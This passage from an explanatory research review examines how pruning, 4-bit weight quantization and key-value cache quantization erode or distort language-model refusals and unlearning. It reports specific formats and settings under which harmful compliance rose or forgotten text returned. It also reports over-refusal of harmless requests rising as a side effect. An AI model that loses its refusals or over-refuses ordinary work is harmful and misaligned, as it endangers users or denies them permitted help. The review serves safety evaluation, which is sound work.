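The share of unsafe responses fell from 22.8% to 1.17%, but over-refusal rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and general helpfulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 on a ten-point scale. Removing the same share of parameters in a single pass left 11.2% of responses unsafe and lowered helpfulness to 2.70. In two larger Mistral models, the stepwise method reduced unsafe responses to about 4% and raised over-refusal by eight percentage points.

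Less selective refusal clearly explains part of this result, but probably not all of it. The pruned model refused 93.2% of harmful requests, up from 55.7%. By the same bell-curve estimate, lowering the refusal threshold enough to double over-refusal would have raised that rate only to about 79%. Si and colleagues also found that pruning hardly changed how well the model predicted the text of unsafe prompts, which suggests that it still understood them. After pruning, it was less likely to begin an unsafe answer and more likely to begin a refusal.

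Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, needed to remove far fewer weights. They used the same subtraction as Wei and colleagues but started from the weights that help produce harmful answers. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. The models kept most of their abilities. Instruction following declined the most, partly because the models refused more harmless requests, such as questions about financial advice.

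To check whether over-refusal explained the whole effect, Orgad and colleagues also disabled the models' ability to refuse. Harmful answers still fell sharply, and the models often produced incoherent text instead. Removing the weights found with malware requests also reduced hate speech, so the same weights mattered for different kinds of harm. But the knowledge remained, and training on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

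Safety training seems to create much of this separation. In OLMo 3, the separation grew during the later stages of training. A version of Mistral 7B without explicit safety training showed no separation once the researchers disabled refusals. The improvement Si and colleagues achieved in Mistral 7B may therefore have come mostly from stronger refusals rather than a lost ability to write harmful answers.

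Some of a model's weights can matter for refusing harmful requests and others for answering them, and ordinary importance scores would tend to rank both groups low. Whether light pruning makes a model safer may depend on which group it damages first. This would help explain why pruning to the same sparsity strengthens refusals in one model and weakens them in another.

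## Can a quantized model keep its quality scores and lose its refusals?

Unlike pruning, quantization can't remove a safety region outright, but it changes nearly every weight slightly and might undo the small adjustments that taught a model to refuse. The risk affects many users, because chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the models that developers evaluated, as Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

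### How rounding can erase a small change

A simple quantizer divides each weight by a step size Δ, rounds the result to a whole number and multiplies by Δ again. For N bits:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w ÷ Δ), with Δ = (largest |w| in the group) ÷ 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the rounding step is 0.1 at four bits and 0.00625 at eight. Suppose safety training moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. At four bits, both values round to 0.5, which erases the change. At eight bits, they round to about 0.519 and 0.538, so most of the change remains.

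Rounding can also enlarge a change. If 4-bit rounding points are 0.1 apart, a weight that training moved from 0.54 to 0.56 rounds to 0.6 instead of 0.5, which is five times the original change. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding points, a change of 0.02 moves one weight in five to the next point, so the average change is still 0.02. Rounding thus replaces many small changes with fewer, larger ones, and only experiments can show whether the trained behavior survives.

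### Unlearned information comes back

The clearest evidence that refusals may not survive quantization comes from unlearning, or training a model to forget particular text, such as private data or copyrighted books. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) took models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, made them forget this text, and then quantized them.

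Some of their methods used gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the text the model should forget. Others used negative preference optimization, which treats that text as an example of a bad answer. To protect other knowledge, the researchers either trained the model on text it should keep or held its predictions on that text close to the original model's. The table shows how closely each model's continuations matched the news articles, on a scale from 0 to 100.

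| Model | Unquantized | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the articles | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on text to keep | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions held close | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 |
| Negative preference, plus training on text to keep | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 |
| Negative preference, predictions held close | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | – | 18.5 |

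After quantization to four bits, three of the four unlearned models reproduced the articles about as well as the quantized original did. Quantization also reversed unlearning's side effects. The first unlearned model's score on questions about news it should have remembered rose from 34.2 to 47.7, close to the quantized original's 48.2. This suggests that rounding undid much of the training update, including its effects on other knowledge.

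Zhang and colleagues report that the unlearned models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge before 4-bit quantization and 83% after it. The 83% figure seems to be relative to the quantized original model, which had also lost some of the knowledge. Relative to the unquantized original, the unlearned models' scores for recall and question answering average about 23% before quantization and 62% after.

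Two popular 4-bit methods that use calibration text, AWQ and GPTQ, gave similar results. AWQ rescales weights to protect those that matter most given the activations they receive. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. The calibration text was general, so nothing in it would have led either method to preserve the forgetting.

Zhang and colleagues explain that unlearning changes weights so little that the original and unlearned weights mostly round to the same values. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) also found that typical unlearning updates are too small to cross rounding thresholds. But the average change can survive rounding even if most individual changes don't, so this may not be the whole explanation. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) considers how sharply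 the loss changes around the unlearned weights. If forgetting depends on precise weight values, even a small rounding error can undo it.

That paper reports that retained knowledge rose from about 13% to 54% on the news data. Zhang and colleagues' recall scores have the same two averages, so the result may not be an independent replication.

Quantization doesn't always undo unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that knowledge returned with every gradient-based method it tested, but by only 0.06 to 0.07 on the paper's scale. *KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method that mostly survived 4-bit quantization. Zhang and colleagues had some success with larger updates to the most relevant parts of the model. For one unlearning method, this cut 4-bit recall of the novels from 66 to zero, but for another it also cut the model's score on a general-facts test from 6.7 to zero.

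Results from unlearning may not apply to safety training, which may change weights more. The unlearning benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used learning rates of at most 0.00001, one-thirtieth of the peak rate used to train Llama 3 8B. Researchers need to measure directly whether quantization also removes refusals.

### An audit of 51 model and format pairs

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether developers can skip safety tests if a quantized model keeps its quality scores. The audit covers six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and storage format, including six baselines. Forty combinations use GGUF, a family of formats common on personal computers, at precisions from 16 bits down to about 2.5. The other 11 use AWQ or GPTQ at about four bits.

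The main quality score was BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer. Kadadekar called a pair a "hidden danger" if this score fell by no more than two points while refusals fell by at least ten. Nine pairs qualified, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints.

The table lists all nine, with changes in percentage points. The last column comes from Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a companion report on the same pairs.

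| Model | Format | Text similarity | Refusals, by keywords | Refusals, by AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | – |
| | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | – |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
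| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |

The paper's headline range of 12 to 68 points comes from the keyword counts, which can miss refusals in unusual wording. At eight bits, Mistral refused 24% of harmful requests by the keyword count but 91% by the judge's. By the judge's count, neither GGUF pair in the table (Q3_K_S and Q2_K) lost as much as four points, so neither would count as a hidden danger. The keyword count can also understate a loss. The largest changes by the judge's count were 56.8 points under AWQ and 51.4 under GPTQ, apparently both in Mistral.

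Milder quantization had little effect on refusals. In GGUF formats with about five or more bits per weight, the refusal rate measured by the judge moved by at most 2.7 points in any model. The same was true of Q4_K_M, a common format that uses about 4.85 bits. Kadadekar still rejected Q4_K_M for Phi-2, but because of a change in truthfulness rather than refusals.

A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. Kadadekar reports that the relabeling changed none of the hidden-danger classifications. But no human checked the labels, and both judges could make the same mistakes.

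### Did quality really hold?

A more serious problem is that Banterhearts ran the baselines and GGUF models in Ollama but the AWQ and GPTQ models in Transformers. If the two programs formatted prompts differently, for example, the effect of that difference would look like an effect of quantization. Running the uncompressed models in Transformers as well would have separated the effect of the software from that of quantization.

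The quality scores add to this doubt. Rounding a model's weights is unlikely to improve it much, yet Llama 3.2 1B's text similarity score rose by more than eight points under both methods. Under GPTQ, its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlapping word sequences, also rose by 27 points, and its coherence score by 18.

The scores may have risen because the answers changed in length or format, in which case the similarity score is poor evidence that the model kept its abilities. A second companion report, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), suggests instead that the model gave long, harmful answers in place of short refusals. This is less likely, because the quality scores come from a different set of prompts, for ordinary tasks such as summarizing and writing code, and the original model would have had to refuse those too.

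Multiple-choice tests would be a better check. Each model also answered 285 questions from MMLU and 200 from ARC, a science test, but the paper doesn't report the scores. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the checkpoints that lost refusals also lost knowledge or reasoning ability.

Kadadekar also compared quality and safety measures in 36 combinations. In every one, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Kadadekar treats this as evidence that the relationship differs between models, but noise could produce the same pattern. If each of six correlations were equally likely to be positive or negative, they would all have the same sign only 3% of the time.

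The audit gives good reason to test refusals directly, but it is weak evidence that AWQ and GPTQ themselves caused the losses. Llama 3.2 3B is the most convincing case because the keyword and judge counts agree and text similarity barely changed, but even for that model, ROUGE-L rose by 18 points under GPTQ.

### Could internal measurements predict the failures?

Kadadekar also examined the internals of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints and the six uncompressed models. In one analysis, Kadadekar classed neurons as "safety-associated" if they were among the 5% in each tested layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. The ratio didn't predict which checkpoints were hidden dangers, because it was about the same in those as in the rest.

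The refusal direction didn't predict the loss of refusals either. Its cosine similarity to the original direction stayed above 0.97 in every quantized checkpoint, including those that lost most of their refusals. Two other probes, which measured the model's uncertainty about its first token and how well its confidence matched its accuracy, also failed. Changes in the wording of refusals were a better warning sign.

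This was a hard test for the probes because all 11 quantized checkpoints had lost refusals, leaving no safe one for comparison. Four of them, all Qwen models, didn't count as hidden dangers because their quality fell too. The probes therefore had to distinguish hidden losses from visible ones. They might still be able to separate safe checkpoints from unsafe ones.

*Silent Alarm* proposes a probe that could show whether a quantized model that answers dangerous requests no longer detects the danger or detects it but answers anyway. Just before the model starts its answer, the researchers read which words it is internally closest to producing, and check whether words about risk and refusal are more prominent for dangerous requests than for harmless ones that sound alarming.

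### Precision and sampling temperature

A larger study from the same month had more reassuring results. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at eight bits with GPTQ and at four bits with AWQ. It also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, from 0 to 1. Six AI judges rated about 322,000 responses.

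Four-bit AWQ left harmful compliance unchanged or reduced it in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, whose harmful compliance rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard quantization can be reasonable for models with strong safety training.

They found that temperature posed a larger risk. In vulnerable models, raising it made decisions about the same request much less consistent, even when average compliance changed little. Their measure of instability reached 53% at a temperature of 1. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found the same tendency in Llama 3.1 8B, whose flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. A model that refuses a request once may therefore answer it on a later attempt. Quantization generally didn't amplify this problem, since the combined effect of quantization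 and temperature was mostly no larger than the sum of their separate effects.

Other results also show small changes. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), the share of safe answers from Gemma 7B rose from 92.9% to 93.7% under AWQ and 93.4% under GPTQ. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.3% to 80.6% under AWQ, but this drop is smaller than the standard deviation of about three points. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that quantization raised harmful compliance by 3.0 to 4.4 points in a 7B model and lowered it by 0.7 to 2.0 points in a 13B model. The paper suggests that larger models have more redundancy, but comparing one model of each size isn't enough to show that.

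### The pattern of the rounding error

Kaya's November 2026 study helps explain why these results conflict. For three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, it compares quantized versions with the originals running in the same software, and tests whether a change in refusals comes from the particular rounding error or from any disturbance of that size.

Kaya ran two main tests. In the first, each model continued a compliant reply to a harmful request. The first eight tokens of the reply came from a copy of the model with its refusal direction removed. In the second, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts from scratch. Standard 4-bit rounding made Qwen2.5 3B more likely to continue the harmful replies, but made Llama 3.2 3B less likely to comply with jailbreaks. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

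Kaya then subtracted the rounding error from the original weights instead of adding it. Kaya also replaced the error with random errors of the same size, made by shuffling the real error or drawing new values. The table shows the resulting changes in harmful compliance, in percentage points.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, continuing a harmful reply | Llama 3.2 3B, answering jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
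| Standard 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| The same error, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors (average of six) | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The random errors had an average effect close to zero, while reversing the real error appeared to reverse its effect. Neither reversed result was statistically significant alone, but both differed clearly from the result of real rounding. Compliance changed nearly in proportion to the error as Kaya scaled it from its reverse to twice its normal size. The pattern of the rounding error therefore seems to matter more than its size.

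Six random errors is a small sample, however, and some of them had large effects. In Llama, the three shuffled errors lowered compliance by an average of 4.8 points, almost half as much as the real error did.

These results don't support the idea that quantization generally erases safety training. If it did, Llama should have complied more often. Qwen's result could fit that idea, but it could equally be a chance effect of where its weights lie relative to the rounding points.

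After quantization, Llama refused more often but was no better at recognizing harm. It answered 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused 15.2% of harmless prompts in the same style, up from 9.5%. By the bell-curve estimate applied earlier to pruned models, the separation between the two kinds of prompt was 1.44 before quantization and 1.42 after, so a lower threshold for refusing can explain essentially the whole change.

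Kaya's results also conflict with Kadadekar's. In Kadadekar's audit, AWQ and GPTQ cut refusals in Llama 3.2 3B by more than 20 points. In Kaya's tests of the same model, AWQ didn't significantly change compliance with jailbreaks, and GPTQ reduced it by 5.2 points. The two studies used different prompts and quantization settings, so the contradiction isn't exact, but it strengthens the suspicion that software differences affected the audit.

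After 8-bit quantization, the judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of the prompts with a prewritten start, but the overall rate barely changed because the changes in each direction nearly canceled out. A conditional flip rate counts only the changes toward compliance, so it can be above zero even when the rounding is harmless.

The size of the Qwen effect is uncertain. The increase was 6.2 points by the judge's labels and 19.4 by human labels, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4 for the human figure. Much of the disagreement came from replies that reached the length limit just as they began to comply. Kaya was the only human labeler, but did not know which format had produced each reply.

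### Quantizing with refusals in mind

The simplest remedy is to use more bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests, and most of the forgetting in Zhang and colleagues' experiments persisted at 8 bits. But an 8-bit model takes about twice as much memory as a 4-bit one, so researchers have also tried to make 4-bit quantization safer.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changed what the quantizer tries to preserve. Standard methods keep the compressed model's outputs close to the original's. Their alignment-aware method also pushes the outputs away from those of the base model, the version from before safety training:

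loss = KL(chat model, quantized model) − 0.75 × KL(base model, quantized model)

KL is the divergence introduced earlier, measured here between next-token predictions. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability. The second covers the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most, because those differences show what the later training changed. The method can therefore calibrate on ordinary Wikipedia text and doesn't need a collection of harmful requests.

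Wee and colleagues tested this by rounding both weights and activations to four bits, which is harsher than rounding the weights alone. The table shows accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, unquantized | 50.3 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| Chat model, unquantized | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| Chat model, best existing 4-bit method | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
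| Chat model, alignment-aware method | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

The new method recovered about half of the remaining loss in Llama 3.1, nearly three-quarters in Llama 2 and a tenth in Qwen2. Average accuracy on 11 general tasks rose slightly in Llama 3.1 but fell by 1.1 points in Llama 2 and 0.6 in Qwen2. The safety scores measure how often a model chooses the safe answer to a multiple-choice question, so they don't show how many refusals of harmful requests the method preserves.

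*Q-resafe* instead repairs a model by fine-tuning it after quantization. Wee and colleagues object that this requires additional curated data and works only when the weights alone are quantized and some of them are kept at higher precision. The Q-resafe tests used 49 responses to each request, generated under different sampling settings. In one example, lowering Llama 2 7B's temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a refusal into a harmful answer, so a higher temperature isn't always riskier.

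In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le proposes projecting the quantized weights back into subspaces associated with safety. This depends on finding directions specific to safety, but Ponkshe and colleagues found none among the strongest directions of safety training. Projecting onto those strongest directions might restore both general abilities and refusals, or neither.

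## Why can perplexity stay flat while refusals disappear?

An operator can quantize a model's key-value cache, which serves as its working memory, without changing the weights, and then check the result by measuring perplexity. Xu and colleagues tested whether that check can miss a loss of refusals.

### What the cache holds

A language model generates one token at a time. For every token in the conversation, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To generate the next token, the model uses the keys to compute how relevant each earlier token is, then adds up the values, weighted by relevance. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model stores them instead of recomputing them at every step.

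The cache grows with the conversation. In Mistral Small 24B, each token adds 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers in each of 40 layers, or 81,920 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a 32,000-token conversation takes about 5.2 gigabytes, and every conversation on the server needs its own cache. Storing the numbers in four bits reduces this to 1.3 gigabytes, which leaves room for longer texts or more users.

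Xu and colleagues call cache quantization a production default. But in their own test of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, the automatic setting kept the cache at 16 bits. Switching to eight bits requires setting only one option.

### Eleven models at falling precision

Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 1,894 prompts. These included 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 320 from HarmBench, two public test sets. Another 450 prompts came from XSTest, and 250 of those only sound harmful. The rest were 541 tests of instruction following and 63 prompts of the team's own. A classifier labeled each response as refusal or compliance, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of 200 responses. In most experiments, the researchers simulated a smaller cache by rounding the keys and values as the model ran.

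The table shows AdvBench results and perplexity on Wikipedia text. The last column is the conditional flip rate, the share of original refusals that became compliance.

| Model | Cache precision | Perplexity, relative to 16 bits | Refusal rate | Conditional flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4 bits | 1.03 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 3 bits | 1.26 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% |
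| Gemma 2 9B | 3 bits | 1.5 | 99.0% → 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 bits | 335 | 99.0% → 8.1% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 bits | 4.8 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 bits | 9.1 | 93.8% → 47.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 bits | 1.06 | 99.0% → 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 bits | 6,900 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% |

Mistral is the paper's main example of a silent failure. It lost 50 of its 328 refusals while perplexity rose by only 3%. But it must also have started refusing 44 requests it had previously answered, because the net loss was only six refusals out of 520 requests. At three bits, it refused slightly more often than the original model. Many of these requests seem to have been near the boundary between refusing and answering, and rounding changed Mistral's answers in both directions. A control with random noise of the same size, like the one Kaya used for weights, would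 show how much of this is specific to quantization.

Yi is a better example. At three bits, its perplexity rose by 26% and its refusal rate fell by 17 points on AdvBench and 11 on HarmBench. At four bits, its perplexity rose by 3% and its AdvBench refusal rate fell by three to five points (two of the paper's tables give different figures). But whenever a model lost more than a quarter of its AdvBench refusals, its perplexity had at least quadrupled.

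At six bits, Qwen2.5 7B lost 17 of its 48 refusals on the team's own prompts, and its perplexity rose from 6.5 to 1,803. That is 277 times the baseline, although the paper gives the ratio as 1,803. An instruction-following test would have detected the damage earlier. The model's pass rate fell from 69.5% to 59.9% at eight bits, when refusals on AdvBench had barely changed, and to 16.8% at six.

At four bits, the classifier labeled 97% of responses to the harmless XSTest prompts as refusals, but only 10% of responses to the harmful AdvBench requests. These labels probably mean little when a model is this badly damaged.

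Llama 3.1 shows the opposite pattern, with perplexity nearly five times as high at three bits but few lost refusals. This is partly because the classifier counted garbled answers as refusals. When Xu and colleagues rounded only the keys, Llama lost 18 refusals, but when they rounded both keys and values, it lost only eight. For the 16 prompts that counted as lost refusals only in the first case, the answers were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters with only the keys rounded, but were garbled and averaged 76 characters with both rounded. Llama also refused 30.4% of harmless XSTest prompts at three bits, up from 7.6%.

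### Eight bits in a production server

To check that the problem isn't limited to simulations, Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 7B in vLLM with two 8-bit floating-point (FP8) formats. These formats use some bits for a number's scale and others for its digits. The e5m2 format has two bits for digits, so between 4 and 8 it can store only 4, 5, 6 and 7. The e4m3 format has three, so it can also store 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5.

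With a 16-bit cache, the model refused 99 of 100 harmful requests. It refused 93 with the 8-bit format e4m3 and 69 with e5m2, another 8-bit format. The conditional flip rate for e5m2, meaning the share of the 16-bit refusals that were lost, was 30.3% (95% interval 22% to 40%). Xu and colleagues describe this as about 150 times worse than simulated 8-bit rounding, but the ratio is very uncertain because the simulated rate comes from a single flip among 515 refusals. They don't report perplexity for the server runs, so these results don't show whether an ordinary quality check would have missed the loss.

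### A weak signal in the same noise

Xu and colleagues explain the gap between perplexity and refusals geometrically. In their account, perplexity reflects the whole activation, while refusal depends on a few directions in which the activation is weak. Let h be an activation with d dimensions, and let Πh be the part of it that lies in the r directions that matter for refusal. They define an energy ratio:

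α = (‖Πh‖² ÷ r) ÷ (‖h‖² ÷ d)

This is the average energy per refusal direction, divided by the average energy per direction overall. If rounding adds noise with variance σ² in every direction, the signal-to-noise ratios are:

whole activation: ‖h‖² ÷ (dσ²)

refusal directions: ‖Πh‖² ÷ (rσ²) = α × (ratio for the whole activation)

Suppose the average direction has an energy of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.01 in each direction. The signal-to-noise ratio of the whole activation is then 100. If a refusal direction has only a fraction α = 0.01 of the average energy, its ratio is 1, so the noise is as strong as the signal.

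This result follows from the definitions if the noise is equally strong in every direction. The value of α is an assumption. Xu and colleagues did not measure it, but suggest 0.001 to 0.01 because that range would explain the gap they infer between perplexity and refusals. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations in OLMo-3 vary little along the refusal direction, which makes a low value plausible, but that finding concerns a different model and activations rather than the cache.

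Perplexity could also stay flat simply because the test text came from Wikipedia and contained nothing for the models to refuse. Losing the refusal directions might not affect perplexity on such text, even if those directions were strong. Low energy in those directions would still help explain why refusals fail before other abilities.

Random noise also can't explain the largest collapses. The paper models refusal as a score that exceeds a threshold by some margin m. If rounding adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation s, the chance that a refusal flips is:

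P(flip) = Φ(−m ÷ s)

Here Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x. The chance of losing a refusal is about 2% when the margin is twice the noise and 16% when they are equal. It stays below 50% however strong the noise is, because the noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Gemma lost 92% of its refusals at two bits and Qwen lost 90% at four, so rounding must have pushed these models consistently away from refusing. Kaya's experiments on weights also suggest that the pattern of the error matters more than its size.

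### One scale for large and small channels

The second part of the explanation concerns how a quantizer chooses its steps. Each position in a key or value vector is a channel, and a few outlier channels have much larger ranges than the rest. If all channels share one scale, the largest range R sets the step size for b bits:

step = R ÷ (2ᵇ − 1)

With four-bit quantization and a range of 10, the step is 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67. Suppose a channel that matters for safety ranges only from −0.25 to 0.25. All its values are closer to 0 than to 0.67 or −0.67, so they round to 0 and the signal is lost. If the channel has its own scale, the step is 0.5 ÷ 15, or 0.03, and most of the signal is kept.

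Xu and colleagues derive how much separate scales should reduce the squared error in the safety channels:

reduction = 1 − (mean of the safety channels' squared ranges ÷ R²)

In the example, this is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 100, or 99.75%. It is zero if the safety channels are outliers with the full range. The formula assumes that steps are small compared with each channel's range, but this fails for a channel that a shared scale erases. The assumption matters little here, since a direct calculation for the example gives 99.6% if the values are evenly spread.

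The experiments confirm that the choice of scale affects refusals. In Qwen2.5 7B's most sensitive layer, rounding to three bits flipped 83% of AdvBench refusals when all channels shared one scale, compared with 21% when each channel had its own. The evidence that refusal depends on small channels is weaker. When Xu and colleagues rounded only the half of the channels with the smallest activations, none of the 515 refusals flipped. This result contradicts the explanation for Qwen if those channels kept the outliers' scale, but it is uninformative if they had a finer scale of their own.

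Keys are much more vulnerable to rounding than values. Rounding only Qwen's keys to four bits flipped 92% of its refusals, while rounding only its values flipped 0.6%. The average squared error was about 35 times as large in the keys as in the values.

The FP8 results probably need a different explanation. A floating-point format uses smaller steps for smaller numbers, so a large channel doesn't erase a small one in the same way. Large keys still get large absolute errors, which might be enough to disturb attention.

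### A diagnostic and its repairs

Xu and colleagues turn the comparison of scales into a diagnostic called Per-Channel Reduction, or PCR:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales ÷ flip rate with one shared scale)

To apply it, an engineer first rounds one layer's cache at a time to the precision planned for the finished system, keeping the other layers at 16 bits, and counts the lost refusals on at least 50 prompts. This identifies the most sensitive layer and shows how many others are vulnerable. The engineer then computes PCR at the most sensitive layer, using 20 prompts by default. In Mistral at three bits, separate scales reduced the flip rate there from 34.2% to 7.9%, a PCR of 76.9%. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on a GPU and requires no retraining.

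| Result | Interpretation | Recommended repair |
|---|---|---|
| PCR above 70%, few vulnerable layers | Outliers make the scale too coarse for safety channels | A separate scale for every 64 channels |
| PCR of 30–70%, few vulnerable layers | Safety channels partly overlap with outliers | 16 bits for the most sensitive layer, grouped scales elsewhere |
| PCR below 30% | Safety channels are themselves outliers | 16 bits for the sensitive layers |
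| PCR above 30%, four or more layers with flip rates above 20% | Damage builds up across layers | 16 bits for several layers, grouped scales elsewhere |

The repairs can recover nearly all the lost refusals. Keeping Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits reduced its conditional flip rate from 90.3% to 1.9%, a recovery of nearly 98%. At two bits, grouped scales reduced Gemma's rate from 91.8% to 2.7%, a 97% recovery. But both failures were already visible in perplexity, so these repairs may have improved the model as a whole rather than its refusals in particular. In Mistral, where perplexity supposedly did not reveal the failure, grouped scales recovered only 52% of the lost refusals.

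The paper also understates how much memory the repair uses. It gives the overhead for Qwen as 7%, which is the share of layers kept at 16 bits (2 of 28). Each of those layers takes four times as much space as a 4-bit layer, so the cache grows by 21%. For Phi-3.5-mini, the repair keeps 15 of 32 layers at 16 bits and the rest at 3 bits, an average of 9.1 bits per number. A plain 8-bit cache would be smaller, and with it the model lost only 0.6% of refusals, compared with 6.9% after the repair.

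The diagnostic is less reliable than the repairs. No model had a PCR below 30%, so the category for safety channels that are outliers has no clear example. Qwen scored 54.5% on the team's full prompt set, 70.6% in a 20-prompt calibration and 74.2% on AdvBench. An engineer relying on either of the last two scores would use grouped scales alone, which left Qwen's flip rate at 88.2%. The team found the successful repair by testing different sets of layers. For all three models with scores between 50% and 56%, the reported repair differs from the one recommended in the paper's decision table.

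Xu and colleagues report that the diagnostic predicted the right direction for all ten models they checked on 200 new prompts. But separate scales reduced the damage in all ten, so always predicting an improvement would have done equally well. A more informative test used a different quantizer, which mixes the channels before rounding to spread the outliers' large values among them. At two bits, mixing lowered the flip rate by 92 points in Gemma, 33 in Mistral and 16 in Llama, and raised it by 12 in Qwen. That order matches the models' original PCR scores, which would happen by chance one time in 24, but not the scores computed on AdvBench.

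The models also differed in the layer tests. Rounding only Qwen's first layer to three bits flipped 69% of its refusals on the team's prompts, whereas in Mistral 12 of the 32 layers each flipped more than 10% when rounded alone. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou suggest in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* that refusal is concentrated in some models and distributed in others, which could explain why some studies found a single refusal direction and others found several. But damaging Qwen's first layer may simply break the whole model. Measuring perplexity with only that layer rounded would help distinguish the two explanations.

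### Independent evidence

Xu and colleagues also applied their procedure to OLMo 2 7B, a model they had not used to develop it. Grouped scales reduced the model's flip rate from 64.3% to 1.8%, as the diagnostic predicted. However, the first 20 prompts produced no flips, and the team needed all 63.

The closest independent test found much less damage. Kadadekar (2026), in *Technical Report 145*, compared 16-bit and e4m3 caches in vLLM on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using about 1,000 prompts per model. No model showed a statistically significant loss of safety. The average safety score fell by 0.4 and 0.6 points in the two Llama models and by 3.1 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B, just outside the three-point margin Kadadekar had set for calling the caches equivalent. The damage didn't grow steadily as the context lengthened to 2,048 tokens, and Xu and colleagues also found no steady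 increase up to 8,192.

Qwen2.5 1.5B's score fell by six points on 100 AdvBench requests, the same drop that Xu and colleagues measured in the 7B version with this format. With so few requests, the match could be a coincidence. Kadadekar didn't test e5m2, precision below eight bits or any model above 3 billion parameters, so the evidence for the severe losses still seems to come from one team.

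## Can bias shift for particular groups while the average bias score stands still?

When Xu and colleagues rounded Mistral's cache, the model lost 50 refusals and gained 44, so its refusal rate hardly changed. Answers to questions about social groups can change in the same way. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) quantized ten chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, making one 8-bit and four 4-bit versions of each. They compared these 50 versions with the originals on 13 datasets that test for stereotypes, unfair decisions and toxic language.

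One of these datasets, BBQ, is also the main test in most of the other studies discussed here. Its ambiguous questions ask for something the text doesn't reveal. For example, a question might ask which of two people at an engineering event, a man and a woman, is the engineer. The right answer is "unknown", and the stereotyped answer is the man.

### Flips under a steady average

Hua and colleagues compared each quantized model's answer with the original model's answer to the same question. They counted a bias flip whenever the answer switched between biased and unbiased, in either direction.

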